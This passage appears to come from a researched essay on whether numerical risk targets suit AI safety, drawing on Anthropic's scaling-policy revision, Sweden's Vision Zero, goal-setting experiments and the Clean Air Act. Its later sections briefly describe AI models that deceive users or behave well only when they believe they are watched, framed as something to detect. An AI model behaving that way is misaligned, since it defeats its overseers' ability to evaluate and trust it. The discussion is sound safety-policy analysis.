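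Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, including if other developers didn't make similar commitments, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving a different impression. METR's original proposal also let a developer continue if its competitors were creating unacceptable risks, but the developer had to tell its employees, board and government that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe.

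Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it needed this clause. Karnofsky considered that a reasonable option but thought it would have set a worse example, because other companies would have learned that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also said the old requirements were distorting work on safeguards every day.

That makes the timing look better than if Anthropic had waited for a model to cross the line. But the company's leaders expected that a model might cross it within two years, and the distortions he describes were an early effect of the promise starting to constrain the company. Anthropic may also have benefited from the promise before withdrawing it. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and the promise to stop may well have been one such practice.

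Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" left about releasing models. He objected that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself. He found some useful details in the roadmap, but nothing likely to constrain a company that already cared about safety. Version 3.4 of the policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information.

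Karnofsky concedes that the new text doesn't force anyone to write a good report or set a demanding goal. He thinks no policy could do that yet, because researchers don't understand the risks well enough to write detailed rules. He expects pressure to come from outsiders who compare what companies publish, and from employees who know that missing a goal will annoy their managers and affect their performance reviews. This pressure could work at a company where senior people care about safety, but he admits its strength elsewhere depends on how worried the public is.

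GovAI, the research institute that published Koessler and colleagues' proposal, gave a guarded assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that the company wouldn't keep. But it feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything like the Risk Reports and roadmap. It concluded that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how competitors react. xAI dropped its last numerical limits four months later, but there is no clear sign that it was following Anthropic.

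When he defended version 3.0, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe a policy like this would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had done something similar without having promised to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay in training as well. OpenAI had shelved a model in September. Amodei describes Anthropic's actions as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time, but for now the company itself decides when its safeguards have caught up.

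## The view that an unreachable target can still be rational

Karnofsky and Deming both judge a goal partly by whether people have a way to reach it. The Swedish philosophers Karin Edvardsson Björnberg and Sven Ove Hansson use a looser test. They consider a goal rational if having it helps people get closer to what they want, even if they never get there.

Decision theorists usually take a person's goals as given and study how best to pursue them. Rosencrantz (2006), in *Rational policy goals*, points out that on this approach it makes little sense to call a goal irrational unless it contradicts itself or another goal. Edvardsson and Hansson (2005), in *When is a goal rational?*, instead treat a goal as a tool that can guide people in planning and coordinating with one another, and motivate them to try harder. They call a goal that does this "achievement-inducing".

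### What makes a goal work

Edvardsson and Hansson want goals to be precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating, each of which is a matter of degree.

A goal can be precise in several ways. A government that wants fewer road deaths has chosen only a direction. If it wants no road deaths, it has also chosen how far to go. A goal of cutting deaths by 5 per cent a year from 2020 to 2030 adds a deadline, and amounts to a total cut of about 40 per cent. Specifying who has to act also makes a goal more precise.

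A goal is *evaluable* if people can find out how close they are to it. They can then change course if they are making no progress, and others can hold them to account. Rosencrantz's example of a goal that is not evaluable is cutting pollution to a level too low to measure accurately.

A goal is *approachable* if people can make progress towards it. This is a weaker condition than attainability, which requires that they can reach it. No country will ever fully achieve justice, but a country can free people who were wrongly imprisoned. On this account, the goal of justice is approachable as long as some next step would bring the country closer to it.

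A goal is *motivating* if people want to do the work it requires. This depends partly on what the goal is and partly on how well it meets the other criteria, since people often try harder when they can see how they are doing.

Edvardsson and Hansson classify precision and evaluability as matters of what people can know, and approachability as a matter of what they can do. A target can be approachable without being evaluable, since an engineer could be making a system safer with no way to tell.

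The criteria can also conflict. A vague or extremely difficult goal may inspire people more than a precise and modest one. Adding a deadline makes a goal more precise, but a deadline for something impossible guarantees failure on a known date. Governments often deal with this by setting precise interim targets under an inspiring long-term goal. The interim targets have to cover the most important parts of the long-term goal, or people could meet all of them without getting any closer to it.

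This is a narrow sense of "rational", because a gang's goal of robbing a particular bank by Friday could do well on all four criteria. The criteria help to judge whether a goal will work, but someone still has to argue that the goal is worth having and worth what people would give up to pursue it.

### Vision Zero

The philosophers' main test case is Vision Zero, which the Swedish parliament adopted in October 1997. Its long-run goal is that nobody dies or is seriously injured in road traffic. About 540 people a year were dying on Swedish roads at the time. Parliament set no date for reaching zero, and *Management by Objectives*, from Sweden's transport agency Trafikverket, says everyone knew it couldn't happen immediately.

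Before Vision Zero, officials mostly blamed crashes on drivers and tried to improve their behaviour. Under Vision Zero, they assumed that drivers would go on making mistakes, and gave road and vehicle designers the main responsibility for making those mistakes survivable. For example, Sweden replaced traffic lights at many junctions with roundabouts, which tend to have more crashes but, because drivers have to slow down, fewer deaths. Seat-belt reminders were another cheap improvement. In an observational study of about 3,000 Swedish drivers, 82.3 per cent wore a belt in cars without a reminder, compared with 98.9 per cent in cars with one.

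Critics said from the beginning that Vision Zero was unrealistic. When the government consulted on it, the county council of Jämtland and the municipality of Täby objected that reaching zero would take too much money and administration. Some years later, most of the 20 local politicians interviewed about it called it important but unrealistic. Some saw no point in a vision that nobody could achieve, while others thought it was the only morally acceptable goal.

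Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero*, replied that political ideals such as freedom and justice "will always have to be fought for", and that nobody thinks politicians should replace them with fully achievable goals. They would require only that a goal be approachable. They also compared road safety with safety at work, where governments seldom ask their agencies to find the economically best number of fatal accidents. Inspectors treat every death as a failure, although everyone knows that employers have limited money for prevention. Edvardsson Björnberg (2008), in *Utopian Goals*, examined four objections to such goals and offered a "cautious defense" of them.

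Another criticism was that Vision Zero is imprecise, because it has no deadline and gives no way to weigh deaths against serious injuries. The lack of a weighting was a practical problem by 2005, when deaths had fallen since 1997 but serious injuries had not. Rosencrantz accepts both points, but suggests that the missing deadline may keep the goal flexible and motivating. Rosencrantz also warns that, without a deadline, the government could respond to a missed interim target by setting a weaker one and still be faithful to Vision Zero.

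Some critics think goals like this do harm. Long, writing about "zero harm" policies in mining and construction, argued that unreachable goals make workers frustrated and cynical. Psychologists have some evidence that people stop trying when the gap between a goal and their performance is too large, and Rosencrantz left open whether that applied to Vision Zero. But a road engineer can feel successful without eliminating every road death in Sweden, because making one dangerous junction safe is a visible achievement.

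Cost is a more difficult objection. In 1999 the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik argued that eliminating road deaths could use up so much money that more people would die of other causes. Part of his argument relied on the fact that richer people live longer, and nobody can reliably calculate how many deaths follow from a given loss of national income. But even without that calculation, if the same money would save more lives in hospitals, spending it on roads means more people die. Knowing that road deaths can be brought close to zero doesn't help to decide how much to spend on reducing them.

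### How Sweden missed its first target

In 1998 Sweden's parliament added an interim target to halve road deaths, to no more than 270 in 2007. That required a cut of about 6 per cent a year. Sweden missed the target, averaging about 460 deaths a year from 2005 to 2007, 15 per cent fewer than at the start.

The Swedish Road Administration's *Management by objectives for road safety work* (2008) cites an evaluation which found that Sweden missed its target for road deaths mainly because too few effective measures had been put into practice. Parliament had chosen the number without consulting the organisations that would have to act, or getting commitments from them. A limit on deaths also gave those organisations little help in planning their work. The annual results got too little attention, so a concentrated effort started too late.

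For the next target, the agency worked with the police, local authorities, Toyota, an insurance company and others. It proposed targets for 13 conditions on the roads that affect how many people die, although it had not yet put numbers on all of them. By 2020, for example:

- 80 per cent of driving on state roads would be within the speed limit
- 99 per cent of people in cars would wear seat belts
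- 99.9 per cent of driving would be by sober drivers
- 75 per cent of driving on roads with limits above 80 km/h would be on roads that separate oncoming traffic.

Planners estimated the effect of each improvement separately and got a total of 424 deaths avoided per year. They reduced this by 40 per cent to about 250, presumably because a seat belt and a lower speed can't both save the same person. Subtracting 250 from 460 gives roughly 210, and they recommended a limit of 220.

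Rosencrantz's warning was partly right. Parliament adopted a target of halving deaths between 2007 and 2020, which required a cut of about 5 per cent a year, a slightly slower pace than under the target Sweden had just missed. This time Sweden met the target. Deaths were already down to 223 in 2019, so the fall in traffic during the pandemic can't explain much of the result. In a paper for a vehicle-safety conference, Rizzi attributes a large part of the reduction to improvements in the conditions the agency had been tracking, such as lower speeds, safer cars, more divided roads and greater use of seat belts. The government has since set a target of halving deaths again by 2030.

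Vision Zero was in force throughout both periods, so it can't explain why one interim target failed and the next succeeded. The second target more plausibly succeeded because it was based on a list of measures with known effects. Cars also became safer across Europe in those years, which would have helped Sweden under either target. The unreachable goal may still have been useful, because it gave officials a reason to set another demanding target after missing the first, but we can't tell from Sweden's record whether they would have done so without it.

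### Whether places with targets have fewer deaths

In a 1993 study, Elvik compared Norwegian counties that set numerical road-safety targets with counties that only described their goals in words, over two four-year planning periods, 1982–85 and 1986–89. The counties with numerical targets reduced their accident rate per kilometre travelled by more, and those with very ambitious targets reduced it most. Spending on road safety also made a difference. Elvik found no sign that the other factors in the study explained the result, but lacked data on several more.

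Later studies compared countries. *Association between setting quantified road safety targets and road fatality reduction* (Wong, Sze and colleagues, 2006) examined 14 countries that set targets between 1981 and 1999. It compared deaths before and after each target with deaths in similar countries that had none. Suppose deaths fall from 1,000 to 800 in a country with a target, and from 1,000 to 900 in the comparison countries. Deaths are then at 80 per cent of their earlier level in the first country and 90 per cent in the others. Dividing 0.8 by 0.9 gives 0.89, so the target is associated with an 11 per cent reduction.

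Wong and colleagues found an average reduction of 17.4 per cent across nine countries, according to *Effectiveness of Targets for Road Safety* (2020), a review for the British government by the engineering consultancy WSP. In *An update on the association between setting quantified road safety targets* (2011), Allsop, Sze and Wong found and corrected a mistake in the test for choosing comparison countries, and the average fell by two fifths, to 10.4 per cent. They said their main message still stood, but such a large change means the result depends heavily on which countries count as similar. Elvik had found a smaller difference in 2001, about 5.6 per cent over seven and a half years.

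In more recent data, WSP found that deaths fell by 23 per cent between 2010 and 2019 in countries with targets and by 12 per cent in countries without, although the two groups had done about equally well before 2010. The group without targets contained only Canada, Israel, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and Switzerland had one of the largest falls anywhere. The UK had cut deaths by 43 per cent in the decade to 2010, then didn't renew its national target, and deaths rose by 1 per cent over the next nine years. But traffic had shrunk during the recession around 2008 and grew again later, so the lack of a target may not explain the whole change.

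All these comparisons have the same weakness. A government that sets a target probably cares more about road safety than one that doesn't, and may already be planning new speed cameras and stricter drink-driving laws, so it would probably have reduced deaths anyway. Wong and Sze (2010), in *Is the effect of quantified road safety targets sustainable?*, found that the long-term trend improved in all seven countries they studied, but conceded that the targets may not have caused the improvement. They suggested a target is a useful sign of the authorities' commitment. WSP concluded that nobody can separate the effect of a target from the rest of a country's strategy. Targets probably help a little, but quite possibly do nothing by themselves.

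Ambitious targets are also missed more often. In *The Likelihood of Achieving Quantified Road Safety Targets*, Sze, Wong and Lee examined 55 targets from 29 countries and counted 25 as successes, including some that were still on course in 2012. Countries succeeded with 19 of the 28 targets that required cuts of less than 4.5 per cent a year, but only 6 of the 27 that required more. Sze and colleagues take this as a reason to set achievable targets.

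A country that misses an ambitious target may still save more lives than it would have by meeting an easier one. EU countries aimed to halve road deaths between 2010 and 2020 and were expected to fall well short, yet deaths had fallen by about 24 per cent by 2019. If they had aimed for 15 per cent, they could have announced a success, but more people might have died. Elvik's finding that the most ambitious counties did best is therefore compatible with Sze and colleagues' finding that ambitious targets are usually missed. Which finding should guide a government depends on whether it wants to save lives or keep its promises, and on how much a broken promise would weaken the next one.

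For AI, the main limitation of this evidence is that officials in every country studied already knew ways to reduce road deaths and could count them each year. A target could push officials to use seat-belt laws and crash barriers they had neglected. None of the studies tested whether a target helps when no one has a remedy.

### The criteria applied to AI

The three AI targets in the table are Russell's limit on the risk of extinction, xAI's abandoned limit on lying, and Anthropic's goal of building a better jailbreak-finding system than its outside testers by January 2027.

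| Criterion | Extinction risk below 1 in 100 million a year | Lying below 1 in 2 on MASK | Better jailbreak-finding by a set date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approachable | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Motivating | Unclear | Apparently not very | Apparently |

Russell's limit is only partly precise because it is unclear whether it applies to each developer or to the whole industry. It is probably approachable, since better security and more reliable training should lower the risk. But nobody could measure the reduction, which makes the limit much like Rosencrantz's example of pollution too faint to detect. Swedish officials could see that deaths had fallen from 540 to 460 and that they needed to do more, but AI developers have no similar count to track.

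Frequent small accidents don't solve this problem, because they may have different causes from the disaster people fear. For example, a nuclear plant where nobody slips on wet floors can still have a meltdown.

The defence of Vision Zero also doesn't fit what Russell is proposing. Sweden kept its roads open while people were still dying on them, and counted every death prevented as progress. Russell wants developers to show that they are within the limit before they go ahead, so a developer that got halfway would still have to stop. That requirement needs a different justification, and Russell's is that a company can always comply by not building the system. Edvardsson and Hansson's account would apply more naturally if governments adopted the extinction limit as a long-term aim and let development continue, but Russell would presumably think that defeats the purpose of the limit.

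The limit on lying easily meets the first three criteria, but like any interim target, it can be met without bringing the larger goal closer. It also seems to have motivated xAI very little, since the company soon released a model well above the limit.

Anthropic's research goal, which the company met early, does best on all four criteria, but nobody knows how much the work reduced the risk. Swedish planners could estimate how many lives each interim target would save because they had decades of crash data. AI developers could copy this approach by setting a limit on extinction risk and dated research goals for meeting it, but they would have to guess how much each goal contributes.

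A goal of reducing a harm that already happens often, such as models deceiving users, would be closer to Sweden's interim targets. If outsiders could sample enough conversations to measure how often the harm occurs, people could see progress even if the rate never reached zero.

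## Whether people work better towards a goal they do not know how to reach

Edvardsson and Hansson value goals partly because they make people try harder. Psychologists have tested this since the 1960s, usually by giving people the same task with different instructions. In 1990 Edwin Locke and Gary Latham combined the results into goal-setting theory, whose central claim is that people with a specific, difficult goal perform better than people told to do their best. More than 500 studies had supported this claim by 2004, according to *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation* (Seijts, Latham and colleagues, 2004).

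Locke and Latham reported meta-analyses in which the average advantage of having a goal ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. This means a typical person with a goal does better than about 66 per cent of those without one at the lower figure, and about 79 per cent at the higher. Epton and colleagues later found a smaller average effect, 0.34, in a 2017 meta-analysis of goals meant to change people's behaviour.

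In goal-setting theory, a specific, challenging goal improves performance only if people are able to do the task, are committed to the goal and get feedback on their progress. The effect is weaker on complex tasks. *Learning versus performance goals* (Seijts and Latham, 2005) describes a study of American logging crews that met all these conditions. Crews with a specific, challenging goal cut more timber than similar crews without one. The crews already knew how to fell trees, and each sawyer carried a counter to record the number felled.

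A goal can sometimes lead people to a new method. When the Weyerhaeuser timber company gave its truck drivers a target for trips per day, they began coordinating by radio so that a truck was always waiting when logs were ready. But the drivers already knew how to use a radio. A risk target might similarly push AI developers to use security measures they have neglected. It is much less clear that a target would help them invent a remedy for loss of control.

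### Air traffic control for beginners

Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman ran the best-known experiments on setting goals for people who are still learning. Later researchers usually cite their 1989 article as evidence that difficult goals harm beginners. Their 1988 report to the US Air Force, *Ability/Motivation Interactions in Complex Skill*, contains more mixed results.

The participants, 1,010 Air Force trainees, played air traffic controllers on a computer. A new plane arrived every seven seconds, and they had to move it through three levels of a holding pattern and onto one of four runways. Six rules determined which moves were legal. For example, a Boeing 747 could never use a short runway, a propeller plane always could, and the other two types could use short runways only in certain wind and ground conditions. Trainees gained 50 points for each landing, and lost 10 for breaking a rule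 and 100 for a crash.

In the first experiment, 316 trainees played ten rounds of ten minutes each. After the first round, about half got a goal of 1,900 points for each of the next three rounds. That required at least 38 landings a round, and they had averaged about nine in the first round. The others were told to do their best. Over the remaining nine rounds, the two groups landed about the same number of planes.

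The trainees may not have taken the goal very seriously. On average they predicted they would score about 1,600, and checked their progress towards the goal fewer than five times out of a possible 27. Karnofsky described something similar at Anthropic, where staff lost their urgency about security standards they thought they couldn't meet.

In the second experiment, 142 trainees got a goal only after four rounds of practice. They improved more than the trainees without a goal, although Kanfer and Ackerman reused the comparison group from the first experiment.

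The third experiment, with 552 trainees, gives the clearest evidence that a goal can do harm. Before playing the full game, half spent about 40 minutes answering questions about its rules, and the other half practised the keystrokes. Some in each group then got a goal of 2,200 points a round. The goal helped those who had studied the rules and hurt those who had practised only the keystrokes. Both effects were larger among trainees with lower scores on the Air Force's aptitude tests.

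Kanfer and Ackerman explain this by limits on attention. People with a goal keep comparing their score with it and thinking about how they are doing. Someone who knows the task can spare the attention, but a beginner needs it to understand the rules. Consistent with this, trainees with a goal recalled slightly less about the rules afterwards, scoring about 5.0 out of 14 compared with 5.5. The initial harm from the goal was also small. The experiments support the conclusion that a difficult goal can harm people who don't yet understand the task but may also have no effect, which is narrower than the conclusion often drawn from them.

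### Asking for methods instead of results

Latham and his colleagues then tried a different kind of goal. An *outcome goal* sets a result to reach, such as a score. A *learning goal* sets a number of methods to find, and can be just as specific and difficult.

Winters and Latham (1996), in *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals*, gave 114 business students either a simple or a complex scheduling task. On the simple task, students with an outcome goal produced more correct schedules than those told to do their best. On the complex task, students with a learning goal did better than both of those groups and used more effective strategies.

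Seijts and Latham (2001), in *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals*, had 96 people draw up class schedules, a task they had to learn as they went. Those with a learning goal did best, and those with a difficult numerical outcome goal did worse than those simply told to do their best.

The most detailed of these experiments is by Seijts and colleagues. They had 170 business students each run a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, each representing a year, in a single session of about an hour and a half. Every company started with 7 per cent of the market. Students could change prices, borrow money, buy radio capacity, form alliances and so on. After the eighth year the government deregulated the industry, and the strategies that had worked until then became much less effective.

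All the students learned that market share was the most important measure of success. One group had to do their best to increase it, another had to reach 21 per cent, and a third had to "identify and implement 6 or more strategies" for increasing it.

| Goal | Students | Average final market share | Reached 21 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 59 | 7.5% | 6 |
| Reach 21 per cent | 61 | 6.4% | 1 |
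| Find and use six or more strategies | 50 | 11.1% | 8 |

Only one of the 61 students given the outcome goal of a 21 per cent market share reached it, compared with eight of the 50 given the learning goal of finding strategies. Students with the learning goal also spent longer on the simulation and felt more committed to their goal. The outcome goal neither significantly lowered nor raised the average market share compared with doing one's best, which is surprising because such goals reliably help on familiar tasks.

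Part of the advantage may have come from the instructions, because only the students given the learning goal were told that thinking about strategies leads to better performance. Even with the learning goal, 42 of the 50 students fell short of 21 per cent.

Latham co-wrote all three studies, and the samples were fairly small once divided into groups, so more independent replications would help. A later meta-analysis of goal setting in sport, by Williamson and colleagues, similarly found that goals about how to perform a skill improved performance far more than goals about winning. But athletes usually have a coach who knows the right technique, so the meta-analysis doesn't test what happens when nobody knows it.

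Researchers have also tried adding short-term goals to a distant one. In *The effects of proximal and distal goals on performance*, Latham and Seijts (1999) paid 39 young people to make toys. The price of each toy kept changing without warning, according to a later review by Locke and Latham. People with only a distant earnings goal made less money than those told to do their best, but people who also had short-term goals made the most. The short-term goals probably helped them notice sooner that their approach had stopped working. In the class-scheduling experiment, though, short-term goals didn't improve performance. Interim targets may therefore be most useful when circumstances change and people get quick, reliable feedback.

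### Stretch goals in organisations

A *stretch goal* is one that seems impossible to reach with an organisation's current methods. Advocates say it gets people to break from routine and look for new approaches. They often cite companies that set such a goal and then did something remarkable.

Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, object that people choose these examples after the companies have succeeded. If a hundred companies set a goal that looks impossible and five reach it, management books will describe those five. Gary and colleagues also argue that results from simple, well-defined tasks don't necessarily apply to a whole organisation, where a new strategy can fail and make things worse.

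UNSW BusinessThink's *Why setting stretch goals is a double-edged sword* describes two experiments with a business simulation in which participants managed a start-up in an established industry. Participants worked in teams in the first experiment and alone in the second. Some had a moderate goal for financial performance and others had a stretch goal.

A few participants probably did better with the stretch goal than they would have with a moderate one. Many others gave up on it and set themselves a lower goal, or just tried to avoid bankruptcy. Average performance was no better than with moderate goals, but the results were more spread out, with a few very high scores. Participants with stretch goals also took more risks and were less committed to their goals, and they performed worse once Gary and colleagues adjusted for risk.

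Gary and colleagues describe how a stretch goal can quietly turn into an easier one. In their model, the goal managers actually work towards is a weighted average of the official goal and current performance:

working goal = c × official goal + (1 − c) × current performance

Here c is the managers' commitment to the official goal, from 0 to 1. Suppose a board demands a profit of $100 million from a company that makes $20 million. If c is 0.9, managers aim for $92 million. If repeated failure lowers c to 0.3, they aim for $44 million. The gap between the profit they aim for and the company's actual profit has shrunk from $72 million to $24 million, although profits haven't risen.

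When the gap between performance and the goal is large, managers are more willing to abandon their strategy for a very different one. The gap closes if the new strategy works, but if it fails, the gap grows and they may try another risky change, until the threat of bankruptcy makes them cautious. The same goal can therefore lead to a breakthrough at one company and a series of failed strategies at another.

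Whether a wider spread of results is bad depends on what the goal is for. If ten AI laboratories each pursue an unlikely method for detecting deceptive models and one succeeds, the other nine can copy it, so society might accept the nine failures. But if a stretch goal leads one of the ten to take a risk with a dangerous model, everyone could be harmed. So stretch goals make more sense for research into safety methods than for decisions about releasing models.

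*The paradox of stretch goals* (Sitkin, See and colleagues, 2011) argues that the organisations most attracted to stretch goals are the ones least able to withstand the risks. A struggling company is tempted to risk everything on a dramatic recovery, but it has little money to spend on experiments and little confidence to keep going when they fail. A successful company could afford to experiment but feels less need to. *The Stretch Goal Paradox* (Sitkin, Miller and See, 2017) uses Yahoo as an example of how rarely such goals succeed.

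In *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* (See, Miller and Sitkin, 2023), the same three researchers surveyed people in the US, about half of whom said their employer had used a stretch goal in the past year. They concluded from earlier research that such goals help only when an organisation has both strong recent performance and spare resources, and otherwise tend to be "demotivating and destructive".

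The leading AI companies seem to meet both conditions, since they have recently made very fast progress and have plenty of money. But most of that progress has been in making models more capable, and the companies have no comparable record of success in keeping control of very capable models. A company trying to stay ahead of its competitors may also have few researchers or little computing power to spare, however much money it raises. On this theory, an ambitious safety target would be more likely to work at a company that had first set aside people and computing power for it.

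### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

In 2009 Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues criticized goal setting more broadly in the article *Goals Gone Wild*. They argued that managers treated goals as a harmless cure for poor performance and should instead handle them more like a strong prescription drug. According to the article, specific, difficult goals can make people neglect everything the goal leaves out, take excessive risks, learn less and cheat.

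One of the article's examples was Sears, the American retailer, which set its car repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour in the early 1990s. Staff overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. The article also cited experiments, including one in which people made words out of jumbled letters and reported their own scores. Those with a specific goal were more likely to exaggerate their scores than those told to do their best, particularly when they had only just missed the goal.

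Locke and Latham replied in the same journal with *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and ignoring a very large body of research. They also said goal-setting researchers had already identified most of these dangers and explained how to avoid them. Ordóñez and her colleagues answered that their case rested on experiments as well as anecdotes.

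The two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Four years before the dispute, Seijts and Latham had written that difficult outcome goals sometimes lead people to lie about having met them. Their example was Lucent, a telecommunications company whose chief executive was proud of setting "audacious" goals. A former employee alleged that these goals were unreachable and had led the company to mislead the public. Seijts and Latham called it "foolish and immoral" to set stretch goals, give employees no means of reaching them, and then punish the employees for failing.

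Researchers still disagree about how common the harm is. Scandals such as the one at Sears can't settle this, because people pick them for having gone wrong, just as advocates of stretch goals pick companies that succeeded. To find out, researchers would need to follow a representative group of organisations from the day they set their goals. Locke and Latham are convincing about familiar work that is easy to measure, but their critics are more convincing when the work is unfamiliar and the people being judged report their own results. Both conditions apply to most AI risk targets today.

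### From an afternoon to a decade

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, while research on controlling AI could take decades. Kanfer and Ackerman argue that a goal does harm only until people understand the task, and the trainees understood theirs in less than an hour. A company with a ten-year target might also come to understand its task and then benefit from the target. But researchers working on new AI systems keep meeting problems they don't understand, so they may be beginners again with every new generation of models.

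The limit on attention also applies to one person at a time. *Goal setting in teams* describes the work on learning goals as research on individuals. A company can have one team track a risk target while others concentrate on the science. But the gradual lowering of goals that Gary and colleagues describe has more time to happen over ten years than in one afternoon.

A bigger difference is that the experimenters knew the tasks could be done. In the mobile phone simulation, five strategies worked before deregulation and two after, and students could see their market share after every round. Researchers trying to make the yearly risk of extinction very small don't know whether a sufficient method exists, and they have no score to track their progress.

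Seijts and Latham describe a study of engineers and scientists in Weyerhaeuser's research and development division. Those who helped to set specific, difficult goals for their own job performance improved significantly. Those who received praise, public recognition or money without setting goals did no better than a control group. This is encouraging, but the goals concerned how well people did their jobs, not whether they made a discovery that might be impossible.

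The experiments are therefore decent evidence that a number alone is a poor instruction for researchers who don't know how to reach it. They are weak evidence about whether a public risk target would be useful over a decade, because such a target could also attract money and new people to the problem, and an experiment with a fixed group of participants can't test that. They also have little bearing on a limit meant to stop dangerous systems, since it can work without motivating anyone.

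### A risk target rewritten as a learning goal

The instructions from the mobile phone experiment can serve as a template for AI goals. In the table, the outcome goal for AI is Russell's limit, and the other two AI goals are invented.

| Type of goal | Mobile phone simulation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | Gain as much market share as possible | Make the risk of extinction as low as possible |
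| Outcome goal | Reach 21 per cent of the market | Keep the risk of extinction below 1 in 100 million a year |
| Learning goal | Find and use six or more strategies for gaining market share | By the end of 2028, find and test six ways to detect a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching |

A team with this learning goal would know how to start. It could ask outsiders to train some models to misbehave in secret, mix them with ordinary models, and see which methods it could use to tell them apart. If it had only two working methods by the deadline, it would clearly have fallen short. The learning goal also directs the team's attention to the missing mechanism, whereas a team with only the outcome goal might spend its time arguing about how to estimate the risk.

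The number six would be much harder to justify than it was in the simulation, where a pilot study had shown what students could manage. The goal would also need a rule about what counts as a different method, because a team could otherwise list six versions of one idea. Even finding six different methods might not show that the risk had fallen to any particular level, because a method that exposes models trained to misbehave might miss a model that had learned to misbehave by itself.

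Seijts and Latham recommend setting a learning goal first and an outcome goal once people know how to reach it. If one of the six methods worked well, the company could then set a numerical target for it, such as catching 99 per cent of the models that outsiders had secretly altered. A regulator could meanwhile keep a separate limit on risk as a condition for releasing a model. The researchers would not have to treat that limit as their goal for the year.

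## Whether a legal target brings forth the missing technology

The history of public targets is messier evidence than a short experiment, but it covers decades. Lawmakers and medical organisations have several times set numerical targets before anyone knew how to meet them. Lawyers call a legal standard *technology-forcing* when existing technology cannot meet it and industry must develop technology that can. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, in which Congress required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90 per cent within about five years.

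### Ninety per cent by 1975

Until then, officials had waited for the technology to come first. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require pollution controls on cars sold there. The county's lawyers told him he couldn't until someone had perfected and marketed a device, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). From 1965 the federal government could set limits, but only ones that existing technology could meet. Carmakers therefore had little reason to improve the technology, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest for allegedly conspiring to delay it.

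Congress then stopped basing limits on what was feasible. Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's main Senate sponsor, said industries would "be asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time". From the 1975 model year, a new car could emit no more than 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. Both limits were about 95 per cent below the emissions of a car with no controls. A limit of 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile would follow in 1976.

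Time magazine was only partly right when it later wrote that Congress had tried to "legislate into being technology that did not exist". In a catalytic converter, exhaust passes over a metal such as platinum, which helps carbon monoxide and leftover fuel burn. The Department of Transportation traced one type of converter to research by carmakers and chemical firms in the 1950s. But nobody had made a converter that kept a car within the new limits for 50,000 miles, as the law required, or knew how to produce ten million a year. The lead in petrol also ruined the catalyst.

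The Act let carmakers apply to the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a one-year suspension. The burden was on them to prove that the technology wasn't available, as Russell wants it to be for AI. Five companies applied in the spring of 1972. According to the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the EPA had data from 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had covered 50,000 miles. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency, projected from these results that the companies could probably comply in time, and he refused the suspensions.

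In February 1973 the court told him to reconsider. The judges thought wrongly refusing a delay would do more damage than wrongly granting one. A refusal might halt car production, and by their figures 28 per cent of workers outside farming depended on the industry. An extra year would make the air somewhat dirtier. With the gravest AI risks, wrongly granting a delay could be the worse mistake.

Ruckelshaus explained his second decision to senators that April, in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). By then six of General Motors' newest test cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three met the limits while two nearly did. Ruckelshaus thought models that made up 66 per cent of sales would almost certainly pass, but he worried about faults and shortages if every factory started fitting converters at once. He gave the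 industry its extra year and set temporary limits, which in California were strict enough that new cars would need converters. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so companies could learn to mass-produce converters before they had to fit them to every car. He expected the 1975 controls to cost about $160 more per car than those on a 1973 model.

More than 80 per cent of new cars in the 1975 model year had a converter. The original limits took much longer, because Congress postponed them in 1974 and again in 1977, and also relaxed the nitrogen oxides limit to 1 gram. President Gerald Ford had asked for a five-year freeze, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975). The EPA's *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control* states that new cars first met the amended standards in 1981.

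| Pollutant | Original limit per mile | Original date | When the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 g | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 g | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 g | 1976 | 1994, after a 1 g limit from 1981 |

Carmakers controlled all three pollutants with a different device, the three-way catalyst. It works only if the mix of air and fuel stays within a narrow range, so cars also needed oxygen sensors and onboard computers, which nobody could have bought cheaply in 1970. The limits took effect late, the last by 18 years, but Congress still got most of what it wanted. Even the temporary national limits for 1975 were more than 80 per cent below the emissions of an uncontrolled car.

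### Why some carmakers believed the threat

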